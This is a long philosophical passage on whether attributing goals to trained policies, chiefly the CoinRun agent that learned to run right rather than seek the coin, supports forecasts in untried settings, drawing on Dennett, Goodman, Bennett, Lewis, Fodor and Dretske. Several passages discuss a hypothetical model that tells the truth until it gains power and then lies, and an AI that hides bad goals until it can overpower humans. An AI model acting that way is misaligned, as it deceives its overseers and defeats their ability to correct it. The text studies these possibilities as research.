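The switching goal describes what the agent did, even though it sounds contrived. In every ordinary level the coin is at the right-hand end, so the switching goal calls for the same behaviour as "goes right". It looks complicated only to someone who starts by describing behaviour in terms of coins. Someone who started with directions would call "goes right" the simple goal, and would have to describe a real coin-seeker as an agent that goes right in levels like those seen so far and otherwise heads for the coin. The same symmetry holds between "green" and "grue". The agent received only pixels, so neither "coin" nor "right" was a basic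 term for it, and the simplicity of each goal in English was a poor guide to which one training would produce.

Each further test can eliminate particular rivals. Moving the coin ruled out "seeks the coin", and the permeable wall ruled out "goes to the wall". But someone can always construct another switching goal that fits every test so far, such as "goes right in all the kinds of level that anyone has tried, and otherwise goes left". Few people would take that goal seriously, but the agent's past behaviour fits it perfectly, so Premise 3 requires them to have some other reason for dismissing it.

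### Does the argument condemn all induction?

This use of Goodman is a problem because his construction works on any prediction. For example, the record of a friend who has always returned borrowed books also fits the goal "returns books until next Tuesday, then keeps them". If this rival goal were enough to undermine a prediction, nobody would have reason to expect the friend to return the next book. The further premises that Shah recommends would fail too, because "training favours simple solutions" has the rival "training favoured simple solutions until today".

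The philosopher Marcus Arvan takes the argument nearly this far for language models in an opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares the goal of telling humans the truth with the goal of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lying. Both fit all the data up to that date. Arvan concludes that no research, including research on models' inner workings, could have established beforehand which goal a model had learned. He thinks we can get adequately aligned behaviour only as we do with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But this remedy relies on the kind of prediction that his argument rules out, because everything anyone has observed about people or models also fits the hypothesis that they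 will respond to deterrents until midnight on some later date and then ignore them.

Shah's argument avoids this result if premise 3 requires only ordinary evidence that success will carry over, and not proof against every possible rival. The argument then depends on how much evidence people have besides the record of successful predictions, which varies greatly between cases. For example, an observer can dismiss the goal "seeks the coin until next January" for Langosco and colleagues' agent. The agent had no memory, no clock and no input except the pixels on the screen, and its network stopped changing when training ended, so the date could not affect it. This reasoning relies on how the agent works and on knowledge of computers that people have tested in many other settings. It does not rule out a switch when the coin moves, because moving the coin changes the pixels. Nor would it rule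 out Arvan's example, because the date often appears in a language model's input.

### Why people are easier to predict

The best defence of our predictions about other people is that they draw on background knowledge. We know that we share a nature with other people, and we have seen people in many different situations.

Sharing a nature with other people helps us predict them because they sort the world much as we do. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that we notice what green things have in common because recognising them was useful to our ancestors, while recognising grue things was not. Other people have the same ancestry, so a goal that seems simple to us will usually seem simple to them. We can expect a friend who is collecting coins to recognise a coin on the floor as the same sort of thing as a coin on a shelf. An observer who expects this of a trained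 network assumes that it groups things as people do, which the CoinRun agent apparently didn't.

The long record helps because it is varied. Most adults have known many people through illness, changes in income, and life at work and at home. They have seen the things people want turn up in many different places, so they can distinguish between most of the rival explanations for what people do. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them.

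This reply doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because we know about our shared nature from past cases, and someone could construct a switching version of that claim too ("people share a nature until *t*"). But the reply only has to show that, by the standards everyone uses in other matters, forecasts about people have much better support than forecasts about a newly trained policy, and it does. It also removes the apparent counterexample to Shah's conclusion, because we rely on much more than the intentional stance when we predict what other people will do in new situations.

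Even for people, the stance gives limited support for predictions beyond what was observed. *the artificial intentional stance*, a post about AI systems that would model humans as having beliefs and desires, raises the case of an AI that uses such a model of you to design a novel environment it thinks you would find extremely congenial. The model might fit everything you had ever done and still be wrong about what you would want there. Another person might guess better because they could imagine being in that environment themselves, but neither the person nor the AI would have seen anyone live in it.

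The reply also makes Shah's conclusion more modest. Hardly anyone uses the intentional stance without background knowledge, and no other method of prediction would get far without such knowledge either. The conclusion is still a useful warning, because the background knowledge that supports forecasts about people is so familiar that an observer can easily rely on it when predicting a policy's behaviour without noticing.

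### Predictions the view allows

Shah's argument doesn't apply to predictions within the fitting range, which can have strong support. Suppose that an observer attributes coin-seeking to the agent and correctly forecasts its behaviour in 300 randomly generated levels. If such forecasts failed in one level in a hundred, a run of 300 successes would have a probability of only about 5 per cent. The observer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in a hundred forecasts will fail in further levels from the same generator. This confidence depends on the new levels coming from the same source as the old ones. It doesn't require the observer to have found the right goal, because the switching goal and "goes right" lead to the same forecasts in those levels. Random sampling can't help with Goodman's emeralds in the same way, because no sample taken before *t* can include emeralds first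 examined after *t*.

On this view, a forecast beyond the fitting range needs a further premise and is only as good as that premise. Ngo and colleagues supply one about inductive bias. They argue that the training algorithm selects for low error on the training data and for various biases, such as one towards simple goals, and that simple goals are not necessarily desirable. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that running right is the simpler rule in CoinRun. An observer who had evidence for this before the test would have combined it with the bias towards simple goals and correctly forecast what the agent did. Ngo and colleagues also allow that a policy may learn several goals, which could interact in complex ways in novel situations. If so, a bias towards simple goals may not be enough for a definite forecast.

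Premises about trends and inner workings also have weaknesses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether common assumptions about AI are true enough to rely on. It accepts that AI capabilities have grown with computing power and data, but leaves open whether this will continue. It also holds that nobody has yet devised the techniques needed to list all the goals a system has learned, and that behavioural tests would be inadequate. An observer might still learn enough from a system's inner workings to settle a narrower question, as in the case of the agent without a clock.

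A further premise can count in favour of a switching goal. The same paper finds support for the assumption that an intelligent system with bad goals will hide them until it is confident of overpowering the humans around it. Arvan's imagined model behaves similarly, since it starts lying when it gains power. The date in his example is arbitrary, but a system with something to hide would have a motive to wait for power. An observer who had good evidence that a model had this motive, and could tell when the model could act on it, would have reason to expect the switch even if the model had told the truth in every test. Without such evidence, the switch is one of endless possibilities that fit the model's observed behaviour.

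Weaker assumptions may yield only bounds on what a system will do. Bellot and colleagues assume that some set of causal mechanisms can represent the system's picture of the world, whatever its internal architecture. From this assumption and the system's observed behaviour, they derive bounds on what it could believe in a new environment. Those bounds can still leave the system's choice undetermined, as with the medical AI.

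## The view that a goal attribution already covers untried situations

Shah's argument is about evidence, but a rival view starts from what a goal attribution means. On this view, saying that an agent seeks the coin partly means that it would still go to the coin if the coin were somewhere else. The CoinRun agent would already have run past a moved coin when its training ended, before Langosco and colleagues moved one. It therefore never sought the coin, on this view, and anyone who said it did was wrong from the start, even if all their forecasts had come true.

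When we attribute a goal to a person, we also mean it to cover situations that haven't come up. Suppose a guest always sits next to the host, in the chair by the radiator, but would stay there if the host moved. We would not say that he wanted the host's company until the host moved. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) makes the general point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that our grounds for attributing thoughts and wants to an animal lie in how it does or would behave in actual and possible environments.

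A claim about untried behaviour need not describe the mechanism behind it. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses two robots that Dennett imagined, Ruth and Sally, both modelled on a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's, while Sally runs a different program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The same beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three. The two noughts-and-crosses programs in Shah's example, however, match only under the usual rules. If "it is trying to win" covers what a program would do under reversed rules, the claim is true of the program that searches ahead and false of the one that uses a table, although no ordinary game would reveal this difference.

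### Most predictive over which situations?

Dennett holds in *True Believers* that a system has a belief if it is part of the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour. An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires together, so the same criterion covers goals. He does not specify in which situations the interpretation must predict best, and which goal the CoinRun agent has depends on those situations.

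If only observed situations count, "seeks the coin" and "goes right" fit the agent's behaviour equally well before the test. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be about equally good, with no further fact to decide between them, so there would have been no fact about which goal the agent had until somebody moved the coin. The agent's goal would also depend on who had been watching, which Dennett rejects. He writes that an observer is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did is an objective matter.

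Counting every situation the agent ever actually meets stops the answer from depending on observers, but makes it depend on chance. Suppose the researchers had never moved the coin and had deleted the agent after a few more ordinary levels. The two interpretations would then have fit all of the agent's behaviour equally well, even though the network would have been exactly the same.

Counting possible situations avoids both problems, and Dennett's own examples suggest doing so. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict a stockbroker's order for 500 shares in General Motors, down to the movements of his fingers. If they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they would still miss a fact about what would have happened had the stockbroker moved differently.

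Dennett (1991) adds in *Real Patterns* that to find a predictive pattern of this kind is to find a causal power, which people can test by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. For example, a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign would draw a different crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the crowd better than the colour of its lettering. By this standard, "seeks the coin" implies that the coin's position affects where the agent goes. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally still ran to the end.

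The range of possible situations still needs a limit. An alarm clock is an alarm clock even though it would fail if filled with liquid helium. Similarly, if the CoinRun agent received random static instead of a game, its behaviour probably couldn't be predicted from any goal. A reasonable limit is to count only situations in which the policy stays competent, which is how Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from loss of competence. Levels with a moved coin count, since the agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies. But an observer may not know beforehand where a policy's competence ends, and so may not know exactly which situations the attribution covers.

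"Goes right" predicts as well as "seeks the coin" in ordinary levels and better in levels where the coin has moved, so it predicts better overall under any weighting that gives the moved-coin levels some weight. The choice of weights matters only when each of two interpretations predicts better than the other in some levels.

### Patterns that tolerate error

No interpretation predicts perfectly, so the view needs an account of how wrong an attribution's predictions can be before it should be rejected. Dennett's *Real Patterns* provides one. It shows six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and adds random noise. The noise ranges from a trace in one frame to so much in another that no stripes are visible. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than that,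 whether or not anyone has found it. An almost clean frame has a shorter description, which states the rule and lists the few dots that break it.

Information theory gives the approximate cost of the list. If a fraction *p* of the dots break the rule at random, identifying them takes about

$$900\,h(p)\ \text{bits},\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Listing the wrong dots takes about 73 bits when 1 per cent are wrong and about 730 when 25 per cent are wrong. Stating the rule adds a few more bits, so the striped pattern is still real by Dennett's test when a quarter of the dots are wrong. At 50 per cent, the list takes the full 900 bits, so the pattern is no longer real by that test.

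Dennett treats a frame as part of a much larger body of data and imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both can get rich, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. The choice between them depends on how much errors cost and how much work the better forecasts take.

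This makes it harder to call the coin attribution simply false. Suppose one level in a hundred has a moved coin, and the agent misses about 41 per cent of those coins, as the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues did. Someone who always bets that the agent will get the coin loses only about one bet in 250 because of the moved coins, so by the betting test they have found a real pattern.

Saying that the agent seeks the coin implies that the coin guides it. A defender of the view can answer that the agent usually ends up with the coin, but that pattern in the outcomes doesn't show that the coin guides the agent. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the moved coin only slightly more often than a script that couldn't see the coin. The failures also look systematic. They occur when the coin is off the agent's route, and anyone who knows where the coin is can predict most of them. If the coin's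 position explains when the agent fails to get it, "seeks the coin" poorly describes the pattern behind the agent's successes.

Dennett also describes a case that nobody could correct in this way. Jones and Brown have rival interpretations of a woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, and when they disagree, each is sometimes right, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett argues, Brown's interpretation need not be the better one. Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett does think that interpretations can be refuted, for instance when defending one requires claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

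Ella's case is a more serious problem for the view than the moved coins. The situations that matter most in AI safety are often rare, and a rare situation counts for little in an overall tally of successful predictions. The most predictive interpretation of a policy could therefore be wrong about the case people most needed to predict. Dennett answers that enough detail might have revealed Ella's decision in advance, but that using it means dropping to the design stance or the physical stance.

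### Koch's reply to Shah

Jack Koch, the second-named author of the 2022 CoinRun paper, co-led the project that produced its experiments and then studied Dennett's intentional stance on a research fellowship. Commenting as jbkjr on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he replied to Shah that "reliably predictable" need not mean predictable only in situations already observed. One can require an intentional-stance model of a system to keep predicting its behaviour off-distribution, in which case a goal that fits only the observed behaviour would fail the definition.

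Koch admits that meeting this requirement takes assumptions about the system's cognitive architecture and inductive biases, because the model should match the causal processes behind the behaviour as closely as possible. These assumptions have to hold for the kind of system in question, whether human minds or current AI systems. Shah agrees with all of this in his reply.

They can agree because Koch says what would make an attribution true, while Shah asks what reason there is to expect it to be true. Koch's requirement rules out "seeks the coin" once the policy has been tested with the coin moved. To rule it out before those tests, an observer would have needed to know whether a network of that design, trained on those levels, was more likely to learn to seek the coin or to head in a particular direction. The tests were among the first evidence on that question.

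In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Koch notes a further drawback: adding facts about internal workings to the definition of an agent would allow more specific predictions but make the definition less general. Assumptions that suit small networks trained on video games might support good predictions about those networks but none about a hand-written chess program.

### Bennett's unity condition

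Bennett thinks Dennett is too permissive about attributing goals, and he proposes a restriction that can be applied directly to behaviour. Under his unity condition, a goal must bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Because one kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement, a single mechanism would explain the behaviour, and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing.

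Other animals respond to many different sights, sounds and smells with many different movements. The best single description of the situations in which such an animal acts may be that they resemble situations where it could get food, and the best single description of its movements may be that each would probably get it food in a situation of that sort. Since both descriptions need the idea of getting food, Bennett thinks we are entitled to say that the animal wants food. The word "resemble" allows for mistakes, such as pouncing on something that only looks edible.

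"The agent can get to the right-hand end" describes CoinRun's training levels just as well as "the agent can get to the coin", so the condition gives no reason to prefer the coin as the goal. The condition also casts doubt on the right-hand end as a goal. If the agent in effect presses "right" when the way is clear and jumps when it isn't, a couple of links between stimulus and movement account for most of what it does.

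The mouse in the maze meets the condition more easily, because no single movement gets it to the corner. But while the cheese was always in the corner, every route to the cheese also led to the corner. Meeting the condition therefore supports the claim that the mouse has some goal, but does not show whether that goal is the cheese or the corner.

Bennett's condition does favour the coin as the goal of the agent that Shah and colleagues trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. That agent went for coins wherever they were, so the idea of getting to the coin unites its movements across levels in a way that no direction or place does.

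When two goals could explain the same behaviour, Bennett looks at what else the animal does. He imagines an animal that catches flies but sometimes takes in a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. It might be after flies and take the bark by mistake, or it might be after anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is probably after flies. By the same reasoning, an agent that passes up coins in the middle of a level is probably not after coins.

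The CoinRun agent never encountered a coin in the middle of a level during training, so it had no chance to pass one up. Bennett also considers animals in this position. He suggests that if the animal has no other dealings with flies or bark, perhaps we shouldn't explain its behaviour by thoughts and wants at all. If the rest of its behaviour is complex enough to justify such explanations, we may have to admit that we can't decide what it is after. Before the test, it would have been sensible to say the same about what the CoinRun agent was after.

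Dennett would settle the question by asking why natural selection favoured the behaviour. If the animal's ancestors prospered because it got them flies, we have some reason to say that the animal is after flies and takes the bark by mistake. By the same reasoning, we would call the CoinRun agent a coin-seeker that keeps making mistakes, since touching the coin earned the reward in training. That attribution would be little use for predicting where the agent goes. Bennett argues that we can identify an animal's mistakes from its behaviour alone. His method gives the better answer in CoinRun, but only after someone has moved the coin.

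### Lewis's natural contents

The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, offers another way to break ties. He argues that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really are alike, and physicists aim to discover the most natural properties. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these, so "green" is more natural than Goodman's "grue".

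Lewis applies this to beliefs and desires. When several sets of them fit a person's behaviour equally well, the correct set is, other things being equal, the one with the most natural contents. For example, we should credit someone with a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks naturalness is part of what makes a set correct, not just a way to guess which set is correct.

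Lewis's proposal would also help with a gap in Dennett's account. The length of a description depends on the vocabulary available, and Dennett notes that one of his striped frames would look almost random if someone rewrote it as hexadecimal digits. When two goals leave the same exceptions to list, the choice of vocabulary can decide which has the shorter description. Lewis gives a reason to prefer a vocabulary of natural properties.

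Naturalness clearly counts against the switching goal, which is the counterpart of "grue". It is less clear how to rank the coin and the right-hand end, since both are ordinary goals. "Further to the right" is arguably more natural, because it is a simple spatial relation, while defining a coin takes a shape, a colour or a role in a game. On that ranking, Lewis's principle would have favoured the right-hand end, which turned out to predict behaviour better.

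The same reasoning does badly in the maze where an agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. "Diagonal line" seems more natural than "yellow", because shape is also a matter of spatial relations, while the surfaces that look yellow to us vary a great deal physically. Yet when the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. The argument that yellow is more natural after all, because on a screen it is only a matter of pixel values, is easiest to think of once the result is known. Its plausibility also depends on a guess about what a network that reads pixels learns easily, which is a claim about inductive bias and needs evidence from networks.

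Lewis's principle of preferring natural contents is better suited to people, who do tend to want a long life and not the strange alternative, so applying it to them also gives good forecasts. An observer of a trained policy has to show that training favours the same contents. Otherwise, when two goals fit the observed behaviour equally well, the principle determines which one to name but gives no reason to expect the policy to follow that goal in situations where the two predict different behaviour.

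### What justified the attribution before the test?

Many claims cover situations that nobody has tried. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and we have good reason to think it is, because similar glasses have broken. On this view, the same can be true of a goal attributed to a policy, as long as there is evidence from outside that policy's own record.

There was very little evidence about what the CoinRun agent would do if the coin moved. An observer who initially thought "seeks the coin" and "goes right" equally likely should have given even odds on which way the agent would go, no matter how sure they were that it would get the coin in the next ordinary level. Saying that the agent seeks the coin implies that forecast about ordinary levels and also predictions about other situations, so the attribution can't be more probable than the forecast and may be much less probable.

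The same caution applies to "moves right", which passed the test at the permeable wall. If the agent would competently do something else in some untried kind of level, then on this view "moves right" is already false.

Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. Now there are signs of food that it would have to dig for. Bennett asks what justifies us in expecting it to dig, given its earlier behaviour. He says that he completely overlooked this problem in a 1976 book. His account there allowed that the generalisation "the animal does what gets it food" might be true only by accident.

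Bennett gives two possible grounds for the prediction, evolution and learning. The animal inherited its various mechanisms because they make their owner good at getting food, so it is no coincidence that they all have this effect, and we can reasonably expect the animal to have another mechanism of the same sort. Alternatively, an animal that wants food and learns from experience will get it in ways we have never seen it use. Bennett adds that the animal must have met the relevant clues and tried the relevant movements, even if nobody was watching.

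Neither the agent's training nor its own experience would have supported a forecast that the CoinRun agent would follow a moved coin. Training kept whatever increased the reward, and running right increased it just as much as chasing the coin did. This explains why the agent's skills all helped it reach the coin's usual place, but not where they would take it once the coin was moved. In the agent's experience, the coin had always been at the end of the level, and its network no longer changed after training.

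Bennett's point about learning does help with the agents that trained on some levels with moved coins. An observer who knew about those levels would have had reason to expect these agents to follow a moved coin, without having watched them do it. The observer's evidence would extend beyond the fitting range but stay within the training distribution. The agent trained on coins in the last fifth of each level followed coins placed well outside that region, so an attribution can hold further out than knowledge of the training levels would have justified.

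## The view that a policy's goal is relative to its setting

Another view is that a policy has a goal only relative to a setting. On this view, the CoinRun agent sought the coin in its training levels, so the coin attribution was true there. The attribution was false in levels where the coin was somewhere else, because the agent sought something different in them, and there is no deeper fact about what it wanted all along. A policy's goal can therefore differ between settings even though the policy itself has not changed.

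Dennett's examples of a vending machine and a thermostat make the view plausible, although he was not writing about trained policies.

### A vending machine goes to Panama

The vending machine is an American one that sells soft drinks and contains a device, which Dennett calls a two-bitser, for telling US quarters from other objects. A quarter normally puts the device into a physical state that he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. The device sometimes rejects a good quarter, and some worthless discs, or slugs, also put it into Q. These count as mistakes only because the people who built and use the machine want it to take quarters. Apart from their purposes, one could just as well call the device a detector of quarters and slugs, and then accepting a slug would not be a mistake.

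Somebody then ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 have a different design from US quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, because American mints struck them from the same stock. They therefore put the machine into the same state as US quarters do. Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error in the United States, but in Panama, where the owner wants quarter-balboas, the error is accepting a US quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

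Dennett asks what the state means the first time the machine accepts a quarter-balboa. He imagines that the machine arrives with a counter recording ten years of accepted coins, and asks whether that would make its first quarter-balboa a mistake. His answer depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct detection, whatever the counter shows. If the machine came by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and it gains its new function only when someone sees that it is useful.

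Shipping Dennett's machine to Panama does not by itself change what it detects. Somebody there also has to want it for quarter-balboas. The CoinRun agent is like the machine in that its network stayed the same while the levels around it changed, but when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, nobody gave the agent a new job or chose it for its ability to run right. By Dennett's rule, its job was still to get the coin, and it was doing that job badly. The example therefore supports the claim that whether running past a coin is a mistake depends on what people want the agent for. It gives much less support to the claim that the agent's goal changed when the levels did.

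The machine's job also has no effect on which discs it accepts. In both countries, that depends on the disc's weight, size and material. The description "it accepts discs like these" therefore predicts well anywhere, while "it accepts only quarters" predicts well only where other such discs are rare. "Goes right" and "seeks the coin" differ in the same way.

### The thermostat, the water tank and the train

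In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he decides it was too generous to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The thermostat only distinguishes whether some quantity is too low or too high, and does a certain thing when it is too low. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler.

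Dennett then connects the device to more of the world. He gives it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, such as regulating a tank of water or the speed of a train, where recognising shivering people and checking weather stripping don't help.

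One can write this as a shrinking set. Suppose that the device has *n* connections to the world, and let *J*ₖ be the set of jobs that connection *k* would suit. The jobs that suit the whole device are those that belong to every one of these sets:

$$J = J_1\cap J_2\cap\dots\cap J_n$$

Adding a connection can remove jobs from *J* but never add any. Dennett thinks a rich enough device will have only one interpretation left in practice, though others will always be possible in principle.

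The richer device also registers when its surroundings change and goes into a state that suits the new ones, while the simple thermostat carries on as before. Even people can miss some changes. Dennett uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical make-up. Someone moved there instantly would never know, but any difference they could detect would change their state of mind on arrival.

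### Policies that respond to a change of setting

The thermostat example suggests that the more a trained policy's behaviour responds to differences between settings, the less its goal depends on the setting. Like the thermostat, the original CoinRun agent responded little to such differences. It generally ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was, so the coin hardly affected its route. "Seeks the coin" described it only because the level generator always put a coin where the agent was going anyway, much as the thermostat's state was about the boiler only because of how someone had connected it. Agents trained with the coin moved in some levels went for a moved coin much more often, so its position did affect their route. One can say that these agents seek coins without specifying whether the coin is at the end.

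The relation holds only if the policy responds as the goal requires. In Monster Gridworld, the agent that Shah and colleagues trained on 100-step episodes switched from shields to apples once the monsters were gone. Its goal changes with the setting if we define the goal by what the agent picks up, but stays the same if we define it as getting apples without being caught, since that requires shields only while there are monsters.

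A policy could also detect a difference in its setting and respond by pursuing a different goal. For example, an agent might collect coins at the right-hand end of a level and flee from coins anywhere else. The coin's position affects this agent much more than it affected the original one, yet this agent's goal depends more on the setting. Behaviour that varies with a policy's surroundings is therefore not enough to show that the policy has a stable goal.

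### Does the CoinRun agent have a definite goal in training?

The relative view consists partly in the claim that there was no deeper fact about what the agent wanted. Dennett accepts that this can happen even with people, for example when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves. He compares such cases to a partly melted amplifier, where nobody can say what the wiring diagram is. A stricter realist would insist that the person has definite beliefs that the intentional stance cannot discover. Dennett thinks there is nothing to discover in these "degenerate" cases. He denies that this makes belief subjective, because when and why there is no such fact is an objective matter.

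*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions that fit what the trained agent does in the states visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Anyone who knew that the level generator always put the coin at the end during training could have worked this out before the agent was tested with the coin elsewhere.

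Even if two goals fit everything a policy has done, there may still be a fact about which one it has. Dennett gives an example of what else is needed for there to be no such fact. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, and all the gas it has encountered so far is methane. When a visitor shows the tribe acetylene, they call it glug. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but correct if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Dennett says there is no fact about which it means, because neither the tribe's past behaviour nor its current dispositions favour one meaning over the other.

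The agent's dispositions did favour one goal, since by the end of training it would already have run past a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues call it "experimental unidentifiability" when only the test contains situations that distinguish the intended goal from the one a policy pursues. This limits what observers can learn from training, and moving the coin removed that limit. Showing the tribe more hydrocarbons would not help in the same way, because they would call those "glug" too. By Dennett's standard, therefore, the choice between the coin and the right-hand end is not a degenerate case.

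A better candidate is the agent that collected more keys than it could use. It might value keys for their own sake, or it might hoard them because it falsely believes they are scarce. If an observer may adjust the attributed belief without limit, the two descriptions could predict the same behaviour in every level anyone could build. Dennett would then say that neither description is uniquely correct, and the choice between them wouldn't matter for prediction.

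This kind of indeterminacy therefore can't explain why a forecast failed. If two interpretations predict the same behaviour wherever the policy is competent, an observer can use either. If they differ somewhere and the policy reliably follows one of them there, its behaviour is evidence for that one. Indeterminacy is a problem for forecasting in cases like that of Ella, Dennett's imagined woman, where each of two interpretations is sometimes right and nothing indicates when.

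### Fodor and Dretske's objection

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think that what a mental state is about does not depend on anyone's interpretation. When Dennett raised the example of a vending machine accepting a slug, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because an artefact has only derived intentionality. Its states are about things only because of how people use it, as with the entries in an encyclopaedia, so their meaning changes when the users change. Fodor holds that human thoughts have original intentionality, which they don't get from any user. Suppose someone is taken to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. On seeing one, they may wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is a schmorse. Fodor thinks there is a fact about which of these they believe, however hard it is to find out.

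Dennett replies with a story about a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. The robot must find energy, make plans and form alliances with other robots, and it might act against its owner's interests. If its goals are derived, Dennett argues, so are ours, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes much as the owner built the robot to preserve the capsule. This is a serious challenge to anyone who attributes original goals to people but not to artefacts. It matters less for prediction, because the robot will do the same thing whether its goals are original or derived.

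Dretske tried to explain content without relying on users at all. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats information as something that exists whether or not anyone can interpret it. A signal *r* carries the information that a thing *s* has the property *F* when

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1$$

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. The connection must also be lawful. If every sphere in some place happens to be plastic by sheer accident, a neural state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic.

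This suggests an answer to the relative view. The agent's internal states might have depended on the end of the level and not on the coin, even though the two always occurred together. But the program that generated the levels put the coin at the end every time, so the pairing was not an accident. Dretske also holds that when two properties are lawfully related in the right way, a signal cannot carry information about one without carrying information about the other. If the program's rule counts as a law, a state that carried information about the end of the level also carried information about the coin.

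Whether the rule counts depends on what we treat as fixed. On Dretske's account, a measuring instrument's readings carry information only if we take certain things for granted, such as that its spring won't weaken. He concedes that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what we take for granted. The agent's states carry information about the coin if we treat the coin's place as fixed, but not if we let it vary. So even on Dretske's account, the answer depends partly on which settings we choose, though it is objective once we have chosen them.

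For beliefs, Dretske also requires a history of learning, and he takes a state's content to be the kind of information it developed to carry. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. One of the bird's visual states correlates with red pellets, and because eating them is rewarding, that state comes to cause pecking. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning also produces agents with goals, because it selects outputs for their contribution to later rewards. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality, but could not have it from the moment of its creation. A trained policy might therefore have a goal of its own, unlike a vending machine.

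Fodor objected that this account needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its content and the period when it can be mistaken. The CoinRun agent had roughly such a line, because its network stopped changing when the researchers ended training. But this doesn't settle which content the agent had learned. The reward came from touching the coin, while the behaviour that training produced depended mainly on direction, so a defender of either goal can appeal to the agent's history.

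Fodor's own proposal does better here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he gave this sort of difficulty its best-known form in 1984. If both dogs and blows to the head cause a mental symbol, why does it mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"? Fodor answered in 1987 with a theory of asymmetric dependence. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse says "horse" only because horses already cause them to say it. Horses would cause them to say it even if cows never did, so on this theory the word means only horses.

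Fodor meant this test for mental symbols, but one can also apply it to the CoinRun agent. If the agent had headed for the end of the level only because it was after coins, moving the coin should have drawn it away from there. It generally kept going to the end, which favours the right-hand end over the coin as its goal. The test gives a definite answer here, but only with an experiment outside the training levels, and an observer can see from that experiment where the agent goes whatever theory of content they hold.

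Neither theory has settled the matter among philosophers. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that both fail to do what their authors hoped. According to a blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said that people there accept that nobody ever properly solved Fodor's problem. The post's author thinks the theories still made important progress.

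### Forecasts from a goal tied to one setting

Suppose the franchise holder in Panama is deciding whether to buy American vending machines. Learning that they detect quarters in the United States will not tell her whether they will accept quarter-balboas. Weighing a quarter-balboa would tell her more. The description "seeks the coin in the training levels" was equally useless for predicting what the agent would do when the coin moved. It remained true even when the agent ran past the coin.

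Tying a goal to one setting discourages people from applying it to another, which is an advantage over assuming that the agent would follow the coin anywhere. But someone deciding whether to use a policy in a new setting needs a forecast, and on the relative view they can attribute a goal there only after seeing what the policy does.

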